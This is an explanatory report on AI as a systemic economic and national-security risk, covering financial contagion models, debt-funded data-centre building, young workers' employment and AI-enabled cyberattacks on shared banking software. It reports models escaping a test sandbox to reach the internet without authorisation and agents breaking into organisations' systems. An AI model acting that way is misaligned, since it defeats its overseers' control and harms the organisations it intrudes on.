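# AI as an Economic and National Security Risk, and the Balance Between Mitigation and Innovation

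## What it means to treat AI as a systemic risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a question of economic and national security because banks, power companies, armed forces and government offices now build it into their work. Concern centres on frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at any given time. Some economists, central banks, security analysts and AI developers want governments to treat these models as they would a banking crisis or a weapons threat, because a failure could harm people who never bought or used them. The concern is international. In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an expert group with leaders in Beijing and Cambridge describes the risks as growing from isolated problems into systemic ones across sectors and borders.

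Mitigation means acting on the concern through spending, rules or delay meant to lower the chance or size of harm. It takes money and time, can postpone new medicines and economic growth, and can give a lead to a rival country that takes fewer precautions. Whether mitigation is worth these drawbacks depends a good deal on what kind of danger AI is, and comparing it to banking is a fairly exact claim about that.

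### Systemic risk and product risk

After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the G20 governments asked for a way to tell which banks and markets could bring down the rest. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that comes from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the wider economy. Under this definition, a collapse in share prices is not a systemic event, even if it makes people poorer and badly hurts the economy, unless it also disrupts financial services, for instance because banks with heavy losses stop lending. Anyone who calls a possible crash in AI shares a systemic risk therefore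 has to explain how it would disrupt financial services.

The textbook chapter *Systemic Risk and the Financial System* describes two ways failures spread. In the domino model, one firm's collapse brings down the firms that depended on it, and then the firms that depended on those, which economists call contagion. In the tsunami model, a single shock hits every firm at once because they all hold the same assets or rely on the same supplier, so their failures are correlated even if they have no dealings with each other. More generally, systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads through shared connections and disables a whole system, not only the party that caused it.

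AI fits the tsunami model rather well. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the European Union's financial stability watchdog, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) point out that thousands of companies use models that trace back to very few providers. If many banks rely on one model, a flaw or a corrupt update could make them all err on the same day. The usual stress tests would be poor at catching this because they track what banks owe one another. A similar failure has already happened outside finance. In July 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike brought down millions of Windows computers, and technicians had to repair each one by hand. Cecchetti and colleagues add that the danger comes from how firms choose to deploy AI, not from the technology itself, and that finance relied on the same textbooks and risk software long before AI. They identify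 which features of AI feed which source of systemic risk but do not settle how strong each link is.

Systemic risk differs from ordinary product risk, such as a company's chatbot occasionally promising customers refunds they are not due. The chatbot's losses are small, frequent and mostly independent of one another, so an insurer can estimate them from past claims and pay them out of pooled premiums. Dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. In a systemic failure, all the claims arrive together, past claims give little guidance to their size, and there may be no other supplier. Many of the victims will have had no contract with anyone involved.

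"Systemic risk" has other meanings in AI policy, which causes confusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, uses "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread deployment on society, such as lost jobs. The EU's AI Act uses the term for any risk of large-scale harm from a general-purpose model. A biological attack planned with a chatbot's help would count under the EU's meaning even if no shared system failed.

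### Why markets supply too little protection

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. Externalities are fundamental to the IMF, BIS and FSB definition of systemic risk. Each bank has reason to weigh its own risk against its own return, but much less reason to weigh what its collapse would do to everyone else. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that the same applies to AI, because the leading laboratories are under pressure to outpace competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause.

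Even opponents of exceptional AI controls accept that firms can skimp on safety when they don't bear the cost of failures. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, lists garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and aviation as industries where firms did so until regulators shifted the cost to them. It cites self-driving cars as a more encouraging case, since the cautious company, Waymo, came out ahead, while Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and fell behind. Social media companies had less reason to be careful, because harms were hard to trace to a particular product and regulators were slow. A systemic AI failure that passed through several companies' software would probably be hard to trace too, and each firm could blame another.

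The other half of the economic case concerns rare disasters. Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. In an example with invented numbers, a country faces two AI dangers each year. Fraud has a 50 percent chance of costing $2 billion, so its expected loss is $1 billion. A failure of shared infrastructure has a 1-in-200 chance of costing $1,000 billion, so its expected loss is $5 billion. The infrastructure failure has five times the expected loss of fraud, although an official who served for forty years would have about a four-in-five chance of never seeing one.

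Suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion a year and halves the chance of the infrastructure failure. It saves the country an expected $2.5 billion a year, so the country should buy it. But a developer worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that, so the measure saves the developer only $0.25 billion a year. The difference between the two savings is the externality, and because of it the developer will decline the measure even if it means no harm and calculates correctly.

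The example, like the real debate, has a weakness in that its conclusion depends on an uncertain probability. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 200, the measure saves the country only $1 billion and is a waste of money. The record of past AI disasters is too short to show which estimate is right.

Some scholars argue that human extinction is an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept the logic but doubt that it settles policy. Restrictions in democracies might not lower the danger if authoritarian states carried on with the research. Powerful AI might also prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, which would make its benefit close to infinite as well.

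### Misuse, loss of control and economic disruption

Three kinds of harm recur in the debate, and they call for different defences. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to commit fraud, break into computers or design weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", in the words of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Economic disruption covers the job losses, business failures and financial strain that can follow, without malicious intent or malfunction, when AI performs as its sellers promised or when investors discover that it falls short.

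The evidence for these risks is uneven. By the end of 2025, the panel had good documentation of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons was weaker but still concerning. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice develop such weapons. The panel judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. It found no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI. The panel describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench useless rules while waiting may leave society exposed.

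People who misuse AI adapt, so defenders must either keep dangerous capabilities from them or harden the targets they attack. Loss of control can happen even when no customer intends harm, so checking customers' identities does not prevent it. That danger calls for testing, monitoring and a working off switch. But using the off switch carries its own systemic risk, because a government that shut down a widely used model to stop an attack would also cut off every hospital and bank that relied on it.

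Accidents can reach the same scale. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) uses sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of the "normal accident". In a system with many interacting parts and little slack, small faults combine in ways no designer foresaw, and safety devices cannot prevent every combination. Firms are now adding autonomous AI agents to systems of this type. Jackson expects a steady run of damaging incidents, each well short of catastrophe, with a total cost that could offset much of the economic return from AI.

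One way to set priorities among such different harms is by how hard they are to undo. The World Internet Conference group recommends fast containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly, and long-term monitoring for those that build up slowly, such as harms to employment and education. It reserves testing before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a means of shutdown, for harms that may be widespread and hard to undo.

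### How far safety and innovation conflict

In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive restriction would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, responds that a disaster could also paralyse AI. The paper treats risk management as a prerequisite of American leadership and uses nuclear power as its main example, because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set that industry back for decades. CNAS wants the federal government to build three capacities: awareness of what new models can do, the ability to change policy quickly, and practised incident response. It argues that companies have neither the national security expertise nor the commercial incentive to do this alone. It also wants officials to plan for compulsory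 testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fall short.

Nuclear power is an ambiguous precedent, though, because Winter and Bullock cite it as a victim of overregulation. They reckon that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheap nuclear electricity would have prevented. The two readings are compatible if accidents provoke harsh rules, in which case modest preparation now would help guard against clumsy regulation later. CNAS offers no explicit test of its thesis. A serious AI incident that left public trust and investment intact would count against it, as would a rival that neglected these precautions for years and stayed both ahead and safe. If companies kept voluntarily sharing what the government needed, CNAS's own reasoning would no longer justify compelling them to.

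Jackson makes an economic version of the leadership argument. He argues that the benefits of winning an AI race arrive over many years and should be measured net of losses from incidents. A country that reached advanced AI second but managed it better could therefore overtake the first. His scenarios are hypothetical and assume that the benefits are large. The argument would fail if incidents were rare and did little damage, or if the first country to reach advanced AI gained so much that no later losses could matter.

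Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes an "AI trilemma" among national, economic and societal security. In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026), a Council podcast episode, he restates the goals as staying ahead of China, keeping innovation alive and calming an anxious public. He says that Washington's piecemeal fixes will not do and that these goals conflict in some respects. Long tests before release may reassure voters but slow developers.

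Mallaby himself doubts that the first country to build a model able to write its own successor would win outright, because armies and companies adopt new systems slowly and cautiously. If he is right, a few months' lead at the frontier matters less than it seems, and a government can take more care, which eases the trilemma a little. He would be wrong if a model improved itself so fast that no rival could catch up, however slowly it was adopted. There would be no trilemma if some package of measures served all three goals at once.

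Winter and Bullock believe that such a package exists. The idea was already circulating. According to the record of a May 2025 meeting of 60 experts, held at the United States Studies Centre in Sydney with support from Microsoft and the Australian government, the choice between safeguards and innovation "can be a false one". Winter and Bullock turn this idea into a programme, arguing that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on expert staff, flexible legal powers and information about frontier models. Taxpayers would pay for this, with little cost to developers. Winter and Bullock would accept even a 95 percent chance of wasting the money, because they think the remaining 5 percent chance of success would repay it many times over.

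This claim is narrower than the slogan that safety and innovation do not conflict. Winter and Bullock chose measures that burden developers very little, and they oppose licensing before release and a moratorium on data centres, so they have shown, at most, that the conflict can be postponed. They acknowledge that most of their preparations would be redundant if AI progress levelled off, and that preparation alone would no longer be enough if dire risks appeared when transformative AI was close.

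Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as exceptional. They see it as a normal technology and argue that the best protection against its risks is resilience, meaning defences that work whatever the source of an attack. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to tell whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, because the harm lies in how an attacker combines many innocent steps. They conclude that controls on the model will block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against phishing of any origin, and checks on purchases of dangerous biological materials similarly protect against bioweapons. Defenders also need capable AI to find the holes in their own systems before attackers do. The essay does not address military AI.

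In a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that democracies need the slow work of ordinary policymaking for every technology. Stephen Downes, a blogger who disagrees with them, quotes their three features of an extraordinary intervention: it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government.

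Catastrophic loss of control has been called a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the risk is really zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements all but ruled it out. That possibility is a good reason to do the research, but the risk should still be included in expected-loss calculations in the meantime, just as 2 percent was the best available estimate for YR4 until astronomers measured again.

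The banking comparison most challenges the remedy that Narayanan and Kapoor propose. They concede that a company whose AI agent ran almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophe before the market punished it, and their answer is decentralisation. CNAS (2026), in a later paper on AI markets, also worries about a provider becoming too big to fail, but warns that a scattered market makes it harder to control access to powerful AI and to coordinate on safety. Having more suppliers reduces shared failures but also gives people who want to misuse AI more providers to try.

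*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the essay's central inference. It argues that the gradual arrival of a technology's effects does not show that it will continue to behave like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that rapid adoption of AI by organisations for consequential tasks could count against their view, but in April 2025 they had seen none. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which Jackson cites, almost a quarter of companies already using AI reported at least moderate use of autonomous agents, and only one in five had a mature way of governing them. That is quick adoption, though the figures do not measure how consequential the agents' work was.

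Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a badly behaved system to fail in a minor setting, where its makers would shut it down and redesign it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an isolated test environment and gained unauthorised access to the internet, the first publicly known case according to CNAS. The fault appeared during testing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but the test environment failed to contain the models.

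## How the AI investment boom and job losses could hurt the economy

AI could damage an economy even if every model behaved as its makers intended. Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and if AI earns less than they expect, the losses could spread to lenders and investors far outside the industry. If AI is as profitable as they hope, some of that profit may come from replacing workers. Central banks have closely studied the risk of investment losses. The evidence on job losses comes mostly from labour economists, who disagree about how much AI has contributed to the recent fall in hiring of young people.

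### How technology companies pay for data centres

Much of the spending comes from hyperscalers, the few technology companies that build and run the largest data centres. They used to fund it from their own earnings, but in 2025 the investment AI companies needed outgrew the cash their businesses brought in, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. In December 2025 analysts expected hyperscalers to spend less than $600 billion on buildings and equipment in 2028. By July 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion.

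AI companies are borrowing to fill the funding gap. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's latest estimate, from November, that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total. That is about 8 percent of all bonds from investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Including chipmakers and data-centre operators, the industry is borrowing more than the British government, and the Bank expects it to need still more in 2027.

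Weaker companies are borrowing too. AI companies issued 41 percent of new US high-yield bonds, the riskier kind, in the first half of 2026, excluding bonds that refinanced old debt. At the end of 2025, they made up only 1 percent of a leading index of such bonds. The Bank of England also cites an OECD estimate that the share of private credit (lending by investment funds rather than banks) going to AI investment rose from 9 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025.

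Hyperscalers also have obligations that are less visible than their bonds. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and much of the complexity comes from deals that keep debt off a hyperscaler's own books. Typically, investors set up a separate company, known as a special purpose vehicle, which borrows money and builds a data centre. The hyperscaler signs a long lease on the building and may guarantee part of its value. Lenders accept the deal because a rich tenant backs it, but the loan appears in the vehicle's accounts, not the hyperscaler's.

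The Bank of England estimates that these promises total slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup lending facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The figure is what hyperscalers might have to pay, not a forecast of losses. Much of it is for rent and equipment that they will need if AI sells well, but a company that has signed a fifteen-year lease owes the rent even if its customers leave in the third year.

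### Suppliers that finance their customers

Financing becomes circular when a technology company invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the company's products. In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of extra sales and perhaps $6 billion of extra profit. If investors expect these sales every year and value the company at 25 times its annual profit, its market value rises by $150 billion, although no one outside the two companies has yet paid for any AI.

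Suppliers in many industries finance their customers, which does no harm if the customers go on to earn enough. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether they will. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes the underlying demand for AI hard to gauge. If demand proves weak, the chipmaker in the example loses the laboratory's orders at the same time as its stake in the laboratory falls in value.

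Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, backs the obligations of other companies in its supply chain, which raises a related worry. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank of England flagged this practice in November and that some investors fear a "Bank of Nvidia". A guarantee from a strong company makes a weak one look safer, but it also exposes each company to the other's financial trouble.

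### High share prices and borrowed money

AI companies' share prices already assume years of strong earnings growth. These companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, up from a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 is about half the value of the world's listed shares, so its AI companies account for roughly a quarter of the world total. City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns on AI* quotes Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, as saying that "everybody is currently priced to be a winner". They are unlikely to all win, because they compete for many of the same customers.

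High prices do more damage when investors have bought with borrowed money. Hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors) were borrowing a record amount from their brokers in mid-2026, about 40 percent more than a year earlier. The Bank of England also found rapid growth in leveraged exchange-traded funds, which small investors buy. These funds multiply the daily gains and losses on a group of shares.

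These funds have to sell when prices fall. A fund that promises twice the market's daily return might borrow $100 for every $100 its investors put in, and hold $200 of shares. If shares fall 10 percent, it holds $180 of shares and still owes $100, so its investors have $80 left. To hold twice that amount, it must sell $20 of shares while the market is falling. Such funds hold only about $200 billion in the United States, compared with $15 trillion in ordinary funds, so they could worsen a fall but would be unlikely to cause one alone.

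### What happens if earnings disappoint

Several things could make investors lower their expectations. Shortages of electricity or chips could delay data centres, and much of the chip supply chain is in East Asia, where one disruption could hold up the whole industry. Businesses may take longer than expected to trust AI with important work. Long, complicated tasks may use so much computing that customers find them too expensive. In any of these cases, the companies building AI could earn less than they need even if the technology works well.

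Disappointed investors could then sell AI shares, forcing funds that bought with borrowed money to sell as well. Hyperscalers would find it harder to raise money and would cut their orders. Since a handful of them provide most of the revenue of chipmakers, equipment suppliers and data-centre operators, these companies would all lose revenue at the same time, and the weakest would miss their debt payments. Lenders who had lost money would charge more for new loans, including loans to firms unconnected to AI, and those firms would invest less and employ fewer people.

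In July, Bank of England staff estimated how a hypothetical reassessment of AI's productivity and profits in the United States would affect Britain. In their scenario, US share prices fall by 45 percent over six quarters. Credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments, rise by 3.5 percentage points, and UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. That would be a painful recession, but the Bank judged that UK banks could withstand it because they had passed stress tests in 2024 and 2025 that covered economic damage on this scale.

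The result depends on government bond markets staying fairly calm. In the scenario, investors could still trade US and British government bonds normally, and the Bank of England acknowledged that the consequences could be worse if those markets came under pressure. Such pressure was easier to imagine by November, when yields, the interest rates that governments pay on their bonds, were near two-decade highs in several rich countries. The Bank had market intelligence that hedge funds cutting their debts had contributed to the rise in French yields. Investors also count on AI to raise growth and so help governments carry their debts, so they might lose some confidence in those governments if they lost faith in AI.

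### Why debt spreads losses further than shares do

A company does not have to repay money it raises by selling shares. If it fails, its shareholders lose their money, and the losses largely stop with them unless they borrowed to invest. A company with debts has to make fixed payments on fixed dates, and if it cannot, its lenders lose money, and they may have debts of their own.

Suppose a data-centre company owns $100 million of assets, which then lose 40 percent of their value. If shareholders provided all the money, they lose $40 million and the company carries on. If they provided only $20 million and a lender provided the other $80 million, the shareholders lose everything and the lender gets back $60 million at most. If the lender had funded its loan with $8 million of its own money and $72 million from others, it fails as well, and its creditors lose $12 million. Real lenders spread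 their money over many borrowers to prevent this, but that protects them much less if the borrowers all depend on AI spending and get into trouble together.

Debt also does harm before anyone defaults, because lenders who fear losses charge all borrowers more. In the Bank of England's scenario, wider credit spreads cause about half of the damage to UK output, compared with about 36 percent from lower share prices. The Bank said that a fall in share prices alone would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly, which fits the IMF's distinction between a market crash and a systemic event. It welcomed companies raising money for AI by selling shares, because this leaves them more room to borrow later.

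AI debt is also risky because the assets it pays for may lose much of their value before the loans are repaid. Most of the debt so far runs for more than ten years and has paid for buildings, which may become outdated if they cannot house the latest chips. The chips wear out or become outdated much sooner, and the bank JP Morgan estimates that AI companies may need over $2 trillion to buy them in the next five years. If a borrower failed in year six of a ten-year loan secured on chips that are useful for five years, the lender would have little left to seize. Nobody knows exactly how fast chips lose value. Shortages have kept old ones in demand, but a more efficient generation could make them nearly worthless.

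### The case that the system can cope

AI investment has helped the economy so far. The Bank of England credits it with supporting global growth in a year when conflict in the Middle East raised energy prices. Most hyperscalers started with low debt and high credit ratings, and in July investors were still readily buying their bonds. There was also little evidence then that AI borrowers were crowding out other companies or governments. In November, however, the Bank suggested that AI's demand for capital might be pushing up interest rates around the world.

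In the week before the Bank published its November report, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices then partly recovered. Hedge funds made the swings larger by reducing their borrowing, but according to Morningstar the Bank saw little effect on broader financial markets. It added that a more severe shock could lead investors to sell government bonds to cover losses on shares. The episode was a limited test because it showed more about how markets handle a bad week than about how they would handle a year of missed debt payments.

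Some lenders are already more cautious. EconoTimes notes that lower-rated AI borrowers now pay wider spreads, and Faisal reports that bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar. This could be the start of the trouble the Bank fears, but it could equally be healthy, because lenders who charge weak companies more are less likely to finance data centres that nobody needs.

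Banks matter most here because they handle payments and everyday lending. The UK's banks have been resilient, and the ECB says that euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets. It is more concerned about their strong links with investment funds and other non-banks, which are exposed. A bank that makes few AI loans can therefore still lose money when a fund it finances gets into difficulty.

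### Lower capital requirements at the same time

On the day it published these warnings, the Bank proposed letting UK banks hold less Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that the requirement for major banks would fall by about half a percentage point of their risk-weighted assets. This would match a benchmark of around 13 percent, which the Bank had lowered from 14 percent the year before. Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026) reports that the wider reforms could release an estimated £175 billion of lending.

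The Bank's main reason is that current rules count some risks twice. Banks that lend mostly within Britain hold extra capital because their loans are concentrated in one country, and they also hold a buffer of 2 percent against a British downturn. *英央行降低资本要求释放1750亿贷款 银行股大涨* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, says that recent stress tests did not find these lenders more vulnerable to the economic cycle. The Bank also wants banks to lend more to households and businesses, although banks could pay the money out as dividends instead.

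The government had asked for something similar in HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), a letter dated 28 October. It told the Bank that it expected proposals on overlapping requirements for domestic lending and wanted rules that support investment. The Bank's review had begun long before the letter, so the government did not simply dictate the result.

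The proposal and the warnings are compatible if AI losses would fall mainly on investors outside the banks, because extra capital held against British mortgages does little to protect against a bad data-centre loan in Texas. Still, capital absorbs losses from any source, so it is valuable when several things may go wrong at once, as the Bank now fears. The Bank warned that cutting capital requirements much further would endanger financial stability and growth, because banks would lose the market's confidence sooner after a loss.

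### Job losses as a second channel

Workers who lose their jobs spend less, and some stop paying their mortgages, so widespread job losses could hurt businesses and lenders even while AI companies prosper. The Bank left the labour market out of its July analysis and promised further work on it. In theory, AI could either reduce or increase employment. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), by DG Trésor, the French finance ministry's economics directorate, notes that AI can replace workers by automating their tasks but can also make workers more productive, which gives employers reason to hire more of them.

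The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records through June 2026 from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It follows the same firms over time, sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compares employment in these groups before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

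They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed occupations grew by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025, and older workers had no comparable gap.

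Firms mostly reduced young workers' employment by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing them. After 2022 young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. Their employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where people mainly use it to help them do tasks themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience, and new graduates have mainly textbook knowledge.

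Critics proposed other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed the rise in interest rates, which also began in 2022. The Stanford team checked this by comparing occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap hardly changed. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

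Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations, from 18 to 9 percentage points. The pandemic may have damaged recent graduates' education, and AI may be wrongly blamed for part of the gap. It could also be that AI harms graduates in particular, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data cannot separate these explanations well because none of the least exposed occupations employs many graduates.

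The payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was only about 2 percentage points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The smaller figure could be due to chance. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, so the study could miss young people who found work at small new companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as an early warning and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

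Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. The news site Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a weak job market for young people generally. In the American data, by contrast, young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew.

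Layoff announcements are an unreliable guide to AI's effect on jobs, because companies sometimes blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, according to DG Trésor. Employers' expectations may be more useful. Genre and Parpais, of the Banque de France, report on a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees already used generative AI, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

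None of this amounts to a systemic shock yet. In the Stanford data, the decline in exposed occupations lowered the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by about 6 percentage points, and growth in other occupations offset most of that. This age group is less than a tenth of the sample, so the lost jobs are less than 0.6 percent of the total. The larger worry is that firms that stop training beginners may run short of experienced staff in ten years. The studies also do not establish whether older workers will lose jobs later.

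### Different dangers, different policies

A financial bust would come from companies adopting AI too slowly for its builders to recover their investment, while mass job losses would come from rapid adoption. Governments can prepare for a bust by making companies disclose their leases and guarantees, limiting how much investors borrow, and checking that banks and funds could survive the failure of many AI borrowers at once. These steps would do little for displaced workers, who would need unemployment benefits, retraining and perhaps subsidies for firms that hire beginners. That support would not cover the losses of a pension fund holding the bonds of an empty data centre.

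Policies that address one danger can make the other worse. A government that slowed the use of AI to protect jobs would reduce the income that AI companies need to pay their debts. If it gave those companies financial support to protect their lenders, it might speed up the automation that worries workers.

The two dangers could also occur together. AI's success can hurt investors in other industries, as in early 2026, when advances in AI led investors to doubt the prospects of software companies. AI might also replace many workers without enriching the companies that borrowed to build it, if competition from cheap models forced down the price of AI. Employers and their customers would then keep most of the gains. Governments, many of them heavily in debt, would have to support displaced workers and failing lenders at the same time.

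## How AI capabilities threaten security and shared infrastructure

In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike software update stopped thousands of organisations in a morning. Central banks and security agencies now worry that attackers will use AI to cause similar failures on purpose, because models have become very good at finding flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and power companies share. Some AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, have also broken into real organisations' systems when nobody wanted them to.

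### How one flaw causes many failures

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as reading private records. Finding one in a well-tested program used to take skilled people a long time, which gave the program's users some protection. Advanced AI models dramatically reduce the time and cost of finding vulnerabilities, according to the IMF blog post *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026). The post's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had just released under tight restrictions. Even people with no expertise could use it to find and exploit flaws in every major web browser and operating system.

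In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note from June, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry less about new kinds of attack than about the scale on which AI could repeat familiar ones. Banks buy much of the same software, rent computers from the same few cloud companies and send payments over the same networks. A flaw in one product can therefore expose them all at once, as in the tsunami model of systemic risk.

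Sharing software can make banks fail together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country has 100 banks, and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious outage in any year, so that on average one bank a year has an outage. If their systems are entirely separate, the chance that ten or more go down in the same year is less than one in ten million. If they all run the same software and any outage disables every bank, the average is still one a year, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that the whole banking system stops at once. A regulator who examined the banks one at a time would find the same 1 percent risk at each bank in both cases.

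A bank that isolates its systems against this threat also protects the banks it deals with, so it doesn't receive all of the benefit itself. Adrian and colleagues cite limited private incentives for such protection as one reason for governments to get involved.

### From a flaw to a loss of confidence

According to the IMF, extreme losses from a cyberattack could strain banks' funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets. Suppose attackers exploit a flaw in payment software that dozens of banks use. Bank A has the $5 billion it owes Bank B by noon, but cannot pay because its systems are down. Bank B needed that money to pay Bank C, so it must quickly borrow $5 billion or sell bonds. Many other banks are trying to do the same, so bond prices fall, and even banks whose computers still work lose money on the bonds they hold.

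Confidence in banks can disappear just as quickly. Customers who cannot see their balances do not know whether their bank has lost their money or is only offline, and customers of other banks may withdraw their savings in case theirs is next. Companies that make overnight loans to banks may stop lending because they have the same doubts. Central banks usually respond to a run by lending cash to banks that are sound but short of it. This still helps up to a point, but it cannot repair software, and a central bank needs reliable records to tell which banks are sound.

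In May the IMF identified two limits on this danger. The models with the strongest hacking abilities were not widely available, and financial firms' specialised software is closed to outsiders, which makes it harder to attack than open-source programs. It expected both protections to erode quickly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI was preparing to release its Astra model broadly. OpenAI said the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and it planned to limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first.

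The IMF assumes that some attacks will succeed whatever banks do. It therefore wants banks to practise recovering from attacks and to limit the damage that one breach can cause, which Adrian and colleagues call the "blast radius". It acknowledges that controls that stop attacks from spreading are often costly and complex. Poorer countries may struggle to afford them, and attackers may target those countries. Authorities also need to know which firms depend on which suppliers, and *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) makes better information about these dependencies a priority for central banks.

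Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and runs the Bank of England, also warned the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about frontier AI in a letter before their meeting in North Carolina, which began on 31 August. According to the FSB (2026), he called cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier models, and also raised worries about borrowing and high share prices. He asked governments to prioritise the safe release and deployment of models, and asked financial firms to make sure that they could recover from an attack and that their critical technology suppliers could withstand one. The FSB adds that he wanted governments to act globally, because frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of attacks enough to undermine confidence across the whole financial system.

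Financial regulators have little control over what Bailey asked governments to address. They can inspect a bank's recovery plans, but they have no say in when an AI lab releases a model. The FSB is a coordinating body, and it promised only to look at what it could do within its mandate.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

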